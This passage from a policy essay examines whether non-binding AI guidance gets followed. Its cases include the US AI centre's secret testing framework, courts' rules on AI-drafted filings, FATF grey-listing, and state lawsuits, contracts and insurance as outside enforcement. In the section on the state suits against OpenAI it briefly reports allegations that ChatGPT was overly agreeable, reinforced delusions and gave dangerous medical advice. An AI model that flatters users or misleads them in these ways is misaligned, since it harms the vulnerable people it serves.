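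The American centre's work continued after it was renamed in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their agreements with it, and its testers were working on ChatGPT Agent a month after the change. The switch to "Super Intelligence" is even weaker evidence that the centre's task changed. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government was adopting Trump's term for AI.

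The subject of the guidance did shift, however. In January 2025 the US institute was seeking comments on a draft, described in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), about how developers should manage the risk of people deliberately misusing their models. A year later, under its new name, the centre issued its draft on running automated tests, which is mostly about measuring what models can do rather than what developers should do about danger. Two drafts are not much evidence of a trend, and the newer one is more useful to companies that want to choose a good product. But governments can agree on measurement more easily than on what companies should give up, and the network's documents also shifted toward measurement.

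### The unpublished testing framework

The American centre also has a role in the review of new models that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The public has not been able to read the review's terms, but a White House official told the press that the framework for the tests was ready by its deadline. The tests are voluntary and cover the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

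The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final but did not publish it. It also withheld the measures it would use and the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

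Protect Democracy, the campaign group behind the lawsuit, then received 132 pages of government records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out, apart from the names of two officials involved. Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, argues that the president is using a secret framework to decide which models companies can release, and so is regulating AI while denying it. The White House calls the scheme voluntary. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check what happens to a company that declines to take part or whose model does badly.

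The government has a sound reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train their models on them. The international network also advises evaluators to keep questions private where possible. That reason would not justify hiding which models the framework covers, how the government chooses them, or what it does with the results.

Secrecy also changes how the guidance could work. A developer that has seen the framework may follow it to stay on good terms with the government, but nobody outside government, including customers, journalists and researchers, can check whether it does. In the inequality, the chance of being noticed therefore depends entirely on officials. A developer that has not seen the framework cannot follow it.

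### Moving the centre towards the White House

The American centre lost two directors while the White House was preparing the framework. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has since also been acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

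The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This moves it down the ladder of powers described earlier, from publishing results to collecting them. It can still tell a company about a flaw, but it no longer gives customers a reason to press for repairs or lets rivals compare themselves. A company that wants its tests kept private may prefer this, and so might share more with the centre.

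In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official explained the move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

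The November report relied on two anonymous former officials for its description of the looser, informal arrangement mentioned earlier. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office with the president's attention can get companies to cooperate and still be unable to publish its findings.

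None of this required a change in the law, because no statute defined the centre's duties or protected its director. The UK institute is similarly exposed because it is part of a government department. The Judicial Conference is more secure because Congress wrote its role into federal law.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it instead described the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers, and promised continued American leadership.

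## What happened when courts issued guidance on AI?

Courts began issuing guidance on using AI in 2023, when lawyers were starting to file documents that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Some of the guidance is for judges and their staff, and some is for lawyers and litigants. Courts are easier to study than AI developers because most of their documents are public and anyone can look up a cited case to see whether it exists. But when a document has been checked well, readers can rarely tell whether its author used AI.

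### The American guidance of July 2025

On 31 July 2025 the US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff. A task force of judges, court managers, and technology and chambers staff wrote it. The judiciary did not publish the text. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a letter that the director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) sent that October to Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

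According to the letter, judges should not delegate "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases to AI, and should be extremely careful when using it on new legal questions. Users remain accountable for the result, and should independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it. Courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools. The director described these as "general, non-technical suggestions", meant as guideposts until the judiciary had a permanent policy.

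Outsiders could not detect a violation of several of these suggestions. For example, a judge who thinks briefly about disclosure and decides against it has followed the guidance. The advice to verify is firmer, and errors in two federal judges' orders had just shown why it was needed. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey admitted that their staff had used AI to draft the orders and that the drafts had skipped the usual review. The errors included naming people who were not parties to the case, misquoting a statute and misstating how other courts had ruled, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*.

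Both orders date from the weeks before the guidance went out, so they aren't evidence that it failed, but they show that even a firmer rule can achieve little. Neals's chambers already prohibited staff from using AI to research or draft opinions, but an intern did so anyway. The judge had given the rule only orally, and told Grassley that it was now in writing. In both cases the lawyers on the losing side found the mistakes.

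The judiciary has done little to find out how common such problems are. According to the director's letter, the Administrative Office knows "anecdotally" of judges taking action over suspected AI use in court filings but does not track these cases nationally. It collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, where a statute requires it.

### What the judges' survey can show

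The best evidence on how federal judges use AI is a survey from December 2025, four months after the guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the main federal courts, and 112 replied. About 60 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 per cent used one weekly or daily.

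Some of the answers can be compared with what the guidance recommends:

| Recommendation | What judges reported | Why this is not a measure of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Do not delegate decisions to AI | 2 of 110 used it to "make decisions" and 5 to "inform" them | Most judges would have avoided this without being told |
| Courts should consider defining the permitted tasks | 24.1% had no official policy for their own staff | The advice was for courts to consider it, not for each judge to write a policy |
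| AI education | 45.5% had been offered no training, and 15.7% were unsure | Court administrators provide the training, not the judges |
| Verify everything AI produces | The survey did not ask | |
| Consider disclosing AI use | The survey did not ask | |

None of the questions mentioned the interim guidance, so the survey cannot show how many judges had read it. There was also no earlier survey to compare it with, and no comparison group because the judiciary sent the guidance to every judge at once.

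The figures are also approximate. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at up to 9 percentage points, but that covers only chance, not the possibility that judges interested in AI were more likely to reply. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, saying they did not use AI in their work after reporting that they used at least one of the listed tools.

The written comments reveal more about the guidance than the percentages do. One judge had banned generative AI in chambers until "we get clear directions from the AO", though the AO (Administrative Office) had sent its recommendations four months earlier. Another knew that a task force was looking into policies but did not mention that it had already produced one. Several judges required their clerks to verify anything AI found, as the guidance recommends, but any careful lawyer might have made the same rule without it.

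Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who helped write the survey report, told Law360 in 2026, "There are no standards right now" (*How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*). He and two other judges had by then founded a consortium in which judges ask each other about AI. It had about 350 members by June, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

These judges may have missed the guidance, but more likely they did not think it answered their question. Rodriguez complained that courts had been "woefully deficient" in training judges and checking which AI products were safe for them to use. One survey respondent wrote that the judiciary's approved tools were "basically nil". Judges deciding which product to trust with confidential documents face something close to a coordination problem, which general suggestions cannot solve because they do not name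 a product for everyone to choose. Instead, each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own policy.

The permanent guidance had still not been issued in September 2026. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the task force, updated reporters after a Judicial Conference meeting. The 24-member group had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. Thomas expected more recommendations within a year, which the Conference would then consider. Officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project to write binding rules on AI in federal litigation, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

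Meanwhile, the federal appeal courts had begun using AI for tasks that involve little judging. In Thomas's court, the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49 per cent of the appeals in the previous year, often by hand, and the court uses AI to turn their handwriting into readable text. Three appeal courts also use AI to check filings against their technical rules, so that clerks can ask people to correct and resubmit those that don't comply. These uses are consistent with the guidance, though the courts had their own reasons to adopt them.

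### Three or four declarations

From December 2023, Canada's Federal Court expected lawyers and litigants to declare any AI-generated content in the documents they filed, and it could count these declarations. Under its revised notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), the declaration goes in the first paragraph and covers either the whole document or particular paragraphs.

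Chief Justice Paul Crampton later said on a podcast that the court had received almost 28,000 filings in 2024 and that "only three or four" had declared any use of AI. National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that Crampton offered three possible explanations: people were not using AI to draft their submissions, did not know about the requirement, or were deliberately ignoring it.

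It is very hard to believe that so few people were using AI. Crampton told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. This evidence is weak, because people at conferences are not typical of everyone who files a document, and they may use AI only for email. An American study is more useful. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen US court documents through software that detects AI-written text, and it flagged 1 per cent of documents from 2023 and 18 per cent from 2026, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026).

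If only 1 per cent of the Federal Court's 2024 filings contained AI-written text, as in the American documents from the year before, about 280 filings needed a declaration. That is at least 70 times the three or four that had one. The true Canadian share could have been lower, because detection software makes mistakes and the study was mainly about people who sue without a lawyer, but it would have had to be tiny for so few declarations to be the right number.

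Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation that Crampton did not list. The E-TIPS Newsletter explains that the requirement applies only to content that AI created or generated directly, so a lawyer who asks a chatbot to criticise a draft and then rewrites it by hand has nothing to declare. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, the requirement also does not cover certified tribunal records or expert reports, though experts should mention any use of AI when they describe their methods. Many of the lawyers who raised their hands may have been using AI only in ways that they did not have to declare, or may have believed that they were.

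Some people, especially those without lawyers, probably made no declaration because they didn't know about the requirement. But the court worked hard to publicise it. The court revised its notice, and its judges made a YouTube video, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. In October 2025, nearly two years after the first notice, Crampton still said that very few lawyers had made a declaration. If ignorance had been the main problem, the number of declarations should have risen noticeably as more people heard about the rule. The court has a figure only for 2024, so nobody can check how much the number rose.

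The remaining explanation is that lawyers deliberately stayed silent, and they had good reasons to. Crampton wanted declarations so that the other side could check the citations and evidence more carefully, so a lawyer who makes one invites the opponent to look for mistakes. The court's judges promised in May 2024 not to think less of a document because of its declaration, but they could not promise that opponents or clients would do the same. In the inequality for following guidance, the private benefit of declaring is therefore close to zero or negative, and the chance that anyone notices a failure to declare is close to zero if the lawyer has checked the citations.

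Some lawyers also thought the requirement made little sense. When the first notice appeared, Sookman wrote in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI* that there was no convincing reason to declare AI-generated content that a human had properly verified. If many lawyers agreed, the guidance could not persuade them on its merits either.

### From a $100 penalty to threats of contempt

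Canada's Federal Court, unlike an AI safety institute, can punish people who ignore it. For a year and a half it did not order any lawyer to pay personally for failing to declare AI use. The first such order came in *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration case. The court could not find some of the cases the applicants' lawyer had cited and repeatedly told the lawyer to supply copies. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use Requirements From the Federal Court* reports that the lawyer admitted only after the last of these directions to using Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, without checking the citations.

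According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, Associate Judge Catharine Moore called AI "a perfectly valid tool for counsel to use" but found that the lawyer's delay amounted to "an attempt to mislead the Court". Moore later ordered the lawyer to pay $100 in her costs ruling of 24 June 2025, the Federal Court's *Order and Reasons* (2025).

The penalties then grew. In July another Federal Court judge struck submissions by a litigant without a lawyer from the file for relying on a non-existent decision, and ordered the litigant to pay $500 (Schofield (2025), in *Federal Court judge strikes SRL’s submission in employment dispute over AI hallucination*). In October Crampton described the $100 order as "a signal" and told Schmitz that the court would not hesitate to order larger payments or start contempt proceedings. In June 2026, in a case outside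 that court, a lawyer who had used fabricated citations was ordered to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers. An expert told Law Times that no Canadian court or tribunal had set a higher figure (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

Heavier penalties should make lawyers check their citations, but they may do little to make lawyers declare AI use. In both Federal Court cases, the judges noticed the use of AI because a cited case did not exist, so the sanctions mostly reach people who neither checked their citations nor declared their AI use. Suppose a lawyer who checks every citation has a one in 1,000 chance of being caught using AI without declaring it. A $100 penalty would then cost that lawyer ten cents on average, and a $31,150 penalty would cost about $31.

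A court can avoid this problem by asking for something it can check. Ontario's rules now require lawyers to certify in every written argument that the authorities they cite are authentic, whether or not they used AI. A judge can check this in a few minutes by looking up the cases, but can rarely check whether someone used AI. The Supreme Court of Yukon, one of the first Canadian courts to require disclosure of AI use, added a certification duty in 2026.

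*How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 167 of the 249 had no AI policy and only 19 required disclosure. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator, recommends requiring disclosure while promising not to hold it against anyone. The Federal Court made such a promise and still received hardly any declarations, which is a reason to doubt that the promise is enough.

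Macintosh Zheng also recommends that courts teach people how to check a case, which looks more promising for litigants without lawyers. The Social Security Tribunal tells them in plain language to search for a case in legal databases, and warns that a case they cannot find may not exist. This makes complying easier for people who want to but do not know how.

Fabricated citations have become more common in Canada despite these policies. Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged them in 186 decisions by early July 2026, up from 111 reported in March. The increase does not prove that the policies failed, because AI use was growing and judges were getting better at spotting fabrications. The 167 bodies without a policy could serve as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study.

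Canadian judges seem to have kept their own promises better than lawyers followed the court's notice. The Federal Court pledged in 2023 not to use AI to make its judgments without first consulting the public, and repeated the pledge in September 2025. It has tested AI on the background memos that clerks write for judges. Judges who compared the AI memos with the clerks' preferred the AI version in almost a quarter of cases, but clerks were not yet using AI to draft them. Crampton believed that no judge in Canada was using AI to draft decisions.

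That is one person's impression, but there is a plausible reason for such restraint. Crampton said the courts were watching each other because if one moved too fast, public confidence in all of them could suffer. Canada's chief justices also sit on a 44-member council. Like the nuclear utilities, they are few, meet regularly and expect to share the blame for each other's mistakes. Lawyers who file documents in the Federal Court have none of these reasons for restraint.

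### England's judges on the limits of guidance

The judiciary of England and Wales has published its AI guidance for judges since December 2023, so lawyers and journalists can read it. It makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name and warns them against relying on chatbots for legal research. Its position on disclosure is nearly the opposite of that of Canada's Federal Court. Lawyers who use AI responsibly do not normally need to mention it, though a judge may ask whether they have checked their work.

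Professional bodies had also issued advice to lawyers by June 2025, when the High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v. Haringey*. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, 18 of the 45 cases cited in a claim against a Qatari bank did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for the research, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking.

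The court reviewed the existing advice and concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient" to deal with AI misuse. It referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators and called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps. It warned that in future cases it would ask whether those leaders had done so. This shifted some of the responsibility to people who can supervise a lawyer's work before it reaches a judge.

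The High Court's conclusion is persuasive, but two cases could not establish how much the guidance had achieved. Judges hear about fabricated citations only when lawyers fail to check them, so the court could not see how many others had checked because of the guidance. The judgment does show that some lawyers will ignore clear advice even when they risk their careers. Both sets of lawyers were also breaching a binding professional duty not to mislead the court.

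### Making each court write a policy

California has combined binding and non-binding texts. Its Judicial Council makes rules for the state's courts, while the federal Judicial Conference has no such power over how districts run their affairs. Under Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, any court that does not ban generative AI must have a policy on it. Each policy must meet minimum requirements, including protection for confidential information and checks on accuracy. The council also offers a model policy that courts can adopt or rewrite.

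The rule covers everything staff do, but it covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. For deciding cases, the council issued a separate standard that judges "should" follow. The council has the power to issue binding rules, but it chose advice for the part of the job where judicial independence matters most.

A duty to adopt a policy should lead nearly all of the state's 58 trial courts to adopt one, but the policies may vary in how demanding they are. Training is an early sign of how much they vary. The council does not offer any, according to Law360's June 2026 report, and did not require courts to provide it. San Francisco, Santa Clara, Contra Costa and Calaveras counties made training compulsory anyway, and Los Angeles offers it without a formal requirement. The counties that did more than the rule required were probably those most interested in the subject, so the rule should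 not be credited with all their training.

New York's state court system went further in October 2025 and issued a policy that applies directly to its judges and employees, who may use only the AI products it has approved. An employer can discipline staff who break such a policy, so for them it is much closer to a binding rule than to advice. The system also has an advisory committee to study AI and recommend protections, and its work covers lawyers and litigants as well as judges and staff (New York State Unified Court System (2026)).

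New Jersey's courts gave judges advice and also built an AI system that only court users can access and that keeps their documents on the judiciary's network. The number of users grew from 11 in early 2025 to more than 2,000 in 2026, and all of them are invited to training. Judges who want to protect confidential material don't have to work out which commercial product is safe, because the approved system is also the easiest choice.

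Judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had neither an AI tool nor guidance on AI when Law360 interviewed one of them, Nichole Patton, in 2026. "At this point, we don't know if any of the judges are using AI," Patton said.

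## Who else can enforce guidance when its issuer cannot?

Unlike Canada's Federal Court, which could punish lawyers who ignored its notice, an AI institute can't punish anyone. Its guidance may still gain force if a bank, prosecutor, insurer or customer has its own reasons to penalise companies that fall short of it. The best-measured example comes from the effort to stop money laundering.

### How banks came to enforce rules on terrorist financing

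The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, writes standards for stopping money laundering and the funding of terrorism. It had 39 members when the political scientist Julia Morse described its work in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Its recommendations are not binding and it cannot impose sanctions, but it assesses whether countries, including non-members, have adopted its standards. FATF gives a country with too many failing marks time to improve, and puts it on a public list if it makes too little progress. Most listed countries are on what is usually called the grey list, a mildly worded statement of what each still has to fix. FATF has asked governments to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

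According to Morse, the grey list has force because of how banks react to it:

1. National regulators require banks to screen their customers and look harder at risky ones. Fines for failing to control money laundering came to almost $2 billion in 2021.
2. Banks have no agreed way to judge how risky a country is, so they feed FATF's list into their risk models.
3. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there.
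4. Banks in the listed country press their own government to meet the standards so that FATF will remove it from the list.

Morse tested this account in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) by comparing how listed and unlisted countries changed their laws. Within 60 months, almost all listed countries had a strong law against financing terrorism, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted ones. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt such a law, and those that depended most on cross-border banking moved fastest. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than some listed countries.

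FATF listed these countries because they had the worst ratings. None of them had a strong law in 2009, when about 20 per cent of the countries it never listed did, which makes the rise among listed countries more impressive. But most of them had promised FATF, at a high political level, to fix their problems, and FATF had told them exactly what to fix and was monitoring their progress. The comparison counts the effects of all this as effects of listing, so it cannot show how much was due to the banks. A fairer test would compare countries that only just qualified for the list with countries that only just escaped it.

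Listing also cannot explain the whole change. The number of countries with strong laws rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 about six years later. Morse's data include 47 listed countries, so at least 33 of the roughly 80 new laws came from countries that FATF had not listed. Some of those countries may have passed laws to stay off the list, an effect that a comparison of listed and unlisted countries would miss.

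### Did the banks really withdraw?

Morse also found that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks in different countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, showed that this result depended on only ten of the 47 listed countries, because Morse's analysis dropped every record with a missing value. When they included all 47, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They had to leave out the control variables, but doing so had made little difference in the ten-country analysis, so the change probably came from adding the other countries.

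The newest evidence supports Morse. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of a country's quarterly GDP. When they compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after FATF removed them from the list. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies and on countries that trade a lot, which may partly explain why studies of different countries disagree.

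A government may also change its laws because it expects banks to leave, whether or not they would. In the inequality for following guidance, the chance of being noticed and the resulting loss are the addressee's own estimates. Some of FATF's success could therefore come from governments' exaggerated fear of its list.

It is much less clear that the new laws reduced crime. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show that money laundering fell. Morse reports that terrorist attacks fall after a country adopts a strong law, but warns that countries may pass such laws when they are already taking other steps against terrorism. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* finds that terrorism was still increasing three years after countries were listed. This is also only a correlation, and countries where terrorism is growing may be more likely to be listed.

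### The objection that the enforcers are powerful

FATF's members include nearly every strategically important economy, and they wrote rules that they expected everyone else to follow. Morse raises the objection that a country like Fiji, with few resources and little financial crime, might reasonably ask why it needs the same laws as a financial centre. The United States has gaps in its own rules on trusts and property that let people hide money there.

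The objection also limits what other issuers can learn from the case. Banks take FATF's list seriously because regulators in rich countries fine them for taking on risky customers. Although FATF's recommendations are soft law, these fines are binding, and most of the governments that impose the largest ones belong to FATF. An issuer whose members did not control access to the world's banks could publish an equally careful list and achieve much less.

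FATF also cannot control how far banks go. Some decided that small, poor countries were not worth the trouble, and for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. FATF has since urged banks to judge customers individually rather than cut off whole countries.

No AI institute publishes a comparable list of developers that fall short. Such a list would also need businesses that were obliged to take it into account, as banks are. Most outside enforcement of AI guidance would instead have to come through courts or contracts.

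### When a broken promise counts as deception

American consumer-protection law forbids companies from misleading the public. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce. Companies don't have to make promises about safety or privacy, but a company that publicly makes one and breaks it can be sued.

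Facebook, for example, told users that they could control who saw their information, and the Federal Trade Commission accused it of breaking that promise. Facebook settled by accepting a binding order in 2012. In 2019 the Commission concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. That penalty was for breaching a legal obligation that had grown out of a voluntary promise.

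State attorneys general brought claims of this general kind against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued first, on 1 June. The state's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page about parental controls, and its entire first numbered paragraph is "Not so." The suit alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

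On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, that "no system can be perfect", and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The point about perfection may become a legal defence, since a company can describe a product as safe without promising that it never causes harm.

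These suits concern what OpenAI told consumers about ChatGPT, not the commitments it signed at the White House or in Seoul. An attorney general who wanted to enforce those commitments would face three further problems. Many of the commitments are too vague to break. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker published a safety framework, so it would be hard to argue that breaking a commitment about the framework affected consumers' choices. The state would also have to show what the company did internally.

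States are much better equipped than researchers to check whether a company did the tests it described, because they can demand documents. By June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and had requested information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)). Even an investigation that never leads to a trial could reveal whether the company did the tests.

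The threat of state lawsuits may already be changing some companies' behaviour. Kentucky became the first state to take legal action over an AI chatbot when it sued the company behind Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some companies had begun to change their policies to prepare for investigations, though it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to bad publicity.

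Outside enforcers may not share the issuer's aims. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, and all eight focused on harm to users, especially children. Some also want courts to restrict developers from building self-improving models unless they can show that the models are aligned with human values. This restriction resembles the Seoul promise to hold back models whose risks a company cannot contain, except that a court would decide whether the company had met the condition.

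### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Deception law can be used to enforce only what a company has said. A company can be liable for negligence even if it never signed or adopted anything, because liability depends on whether it took reasonable care. A claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them harm. Published guidance matters mostly to whether the company took reasonable care. A claimant can cite it to show that the risk was known and a precaution was available, and a company that followed it can cite it to show that it was careful.

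Courts do not have to accept either argument. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by an American appeal court in 1932. Two tugs were towing barges of coal along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Hardly any tug operators supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, because a radio was cheap and obviously useful. Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

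An industry forum can give its members only limited legal protection by writing down their existing habits. If all the leading AI developers skipped an inexpensive test that would have prevented an accident, a court could find them all careless, even if the Frontier Model Forum had never recommended the test. A developer that followed an institute's advice exactly could also lose in court if it knew of a danger the advice didn't cover.

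Hand later put the idea into a formula in a 1947 case about another barge. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving is $2.5 million, so a developer that skips the test is careless. Guidance can help a court estimate these numbers, especially if the issuer has tested many models.

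A negligence claim can be brought only after somebody has suffered harm, and the claimant has to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented it. That may be possible when a chatbot has given one person dangerous advice, but it would be much harder after an attack in which an AI model contributed one step among many. Florida's suit will test part of this, since the state is asking the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

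### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A legislature can make guidance more valuable to companies by creating a safe harbour, which protects those that can show they followed a named guideline. Some American states have used NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in this way.

Texas has had such a provision in force since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following NIST's framework is not enough on its own, though summaries often suggest it is. The exemption does not mention correcting the violation.

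The provision adds little to a company's other protections. A company also escapes liability if it finds the violation through its own testing, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, whether or not it follows NIST. Apart from follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies, only the attorney general can enforce the chapter, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Most of the rules for private companies cover only intentional conduct, such as designing a system to encourage suicide. A company that would never do this has little reason to adopt NIST's framework just for the Texas exemption.

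Colorado's 2024 AI act gave companies a much stronger reason to follow NIST's framework. It required them to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. They could show that they had done so by running a risk management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

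This version never took effect. The legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It drops the duty of care, the compulsory risk programmes and the defences, and focuses on notifying consumers and giving them human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defences matters less than it seems, because companies need them less when their duties are clear.

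Together, the two states show that a safe harbour is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Ohio's 2018 data breach law offers companies more, because those that follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, gain a defence against private lawsuits. In Colorado, Shook, Hardy & Bacon expects that many businesses had already adopted procedures to meet the June deadline and must now decide whether to keep them. Those that do may value the procedures for other reasons.

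### Government buyers and insurers

A customer can make guidance binding on a seller by writing it into their contract. NIST's guidelines on protecting sensitive government information are not binding by themselves, but since the end of 2017 the US Defense Department has required contractors that handle such information to follow them. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies about its compliance to get paid may owe three times the government's losses.

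The department relied for years on contractors' own assurances, which proved unreliable. In November 2025 it began phasing in a certification scheme that will require many of them to pass an outside assessment. Putting guidance in a contract gives the buyer a remedy if the seller doesn't comply, but someone still has to check whether it did.

A government could similarly refuse to buy AI models whose developers ignored its institute's advice on testing. The threat would be strongest against a developer that depended on public contracts. It would be weak if the government badly wanted a model that only one or two companies could supply, because the government might then waive the condition.

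Insurers can attach conditions too. The nuclear industry's insurer based premiums on ratings from the industry's peer inspectors, though this was not enough to change the operating company's conduct at Peach Bottom. An insurer can also cancel a policy if the customer obtained it with false answers. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber insurance policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

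Insurance works best when accidents are common enough for insurers to learn which precautions prevent them. Insurers have plenty of claims from ordinary hacking but none from the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent. They may respond by excluding AI from their policies, which gives developers no guidance. The richest developers may not need cover because they can bear many losses themselves.

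### Does outside enforcement make guidance stronger or emptier?

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional investigations and scrutiny of safety practices. The law firm advised AI companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Companies that follow this advice may keep more of their commitments, but they may also make fewer or vaguer ones, because that is the easiest way to avoid breaking them.

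Suppose ten companies would sign a pledge that carried no legal risk, and three of them would change their conduct because of it. If the risk of lawsuits deters four companies from signing, the pledge achieves more than before only if at least four of the remaining six change their conduct. This could well happen, because the companies that drop out are probably those that expected to break the pledge. Signatures are also more informative when unreliable parties avoid signing, as with Article VIII. However, the pledge achieves nothing if the six sign only after their lawyers have changed "will test" to "may test where appropriate".

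The routes differ in whether a company can protect itself by saying less:

| Route | Who acts | Does promising nothing protect the company? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list, as in banking | Businesses that treat listed parties as risky | No | No comparable list of AI developers |
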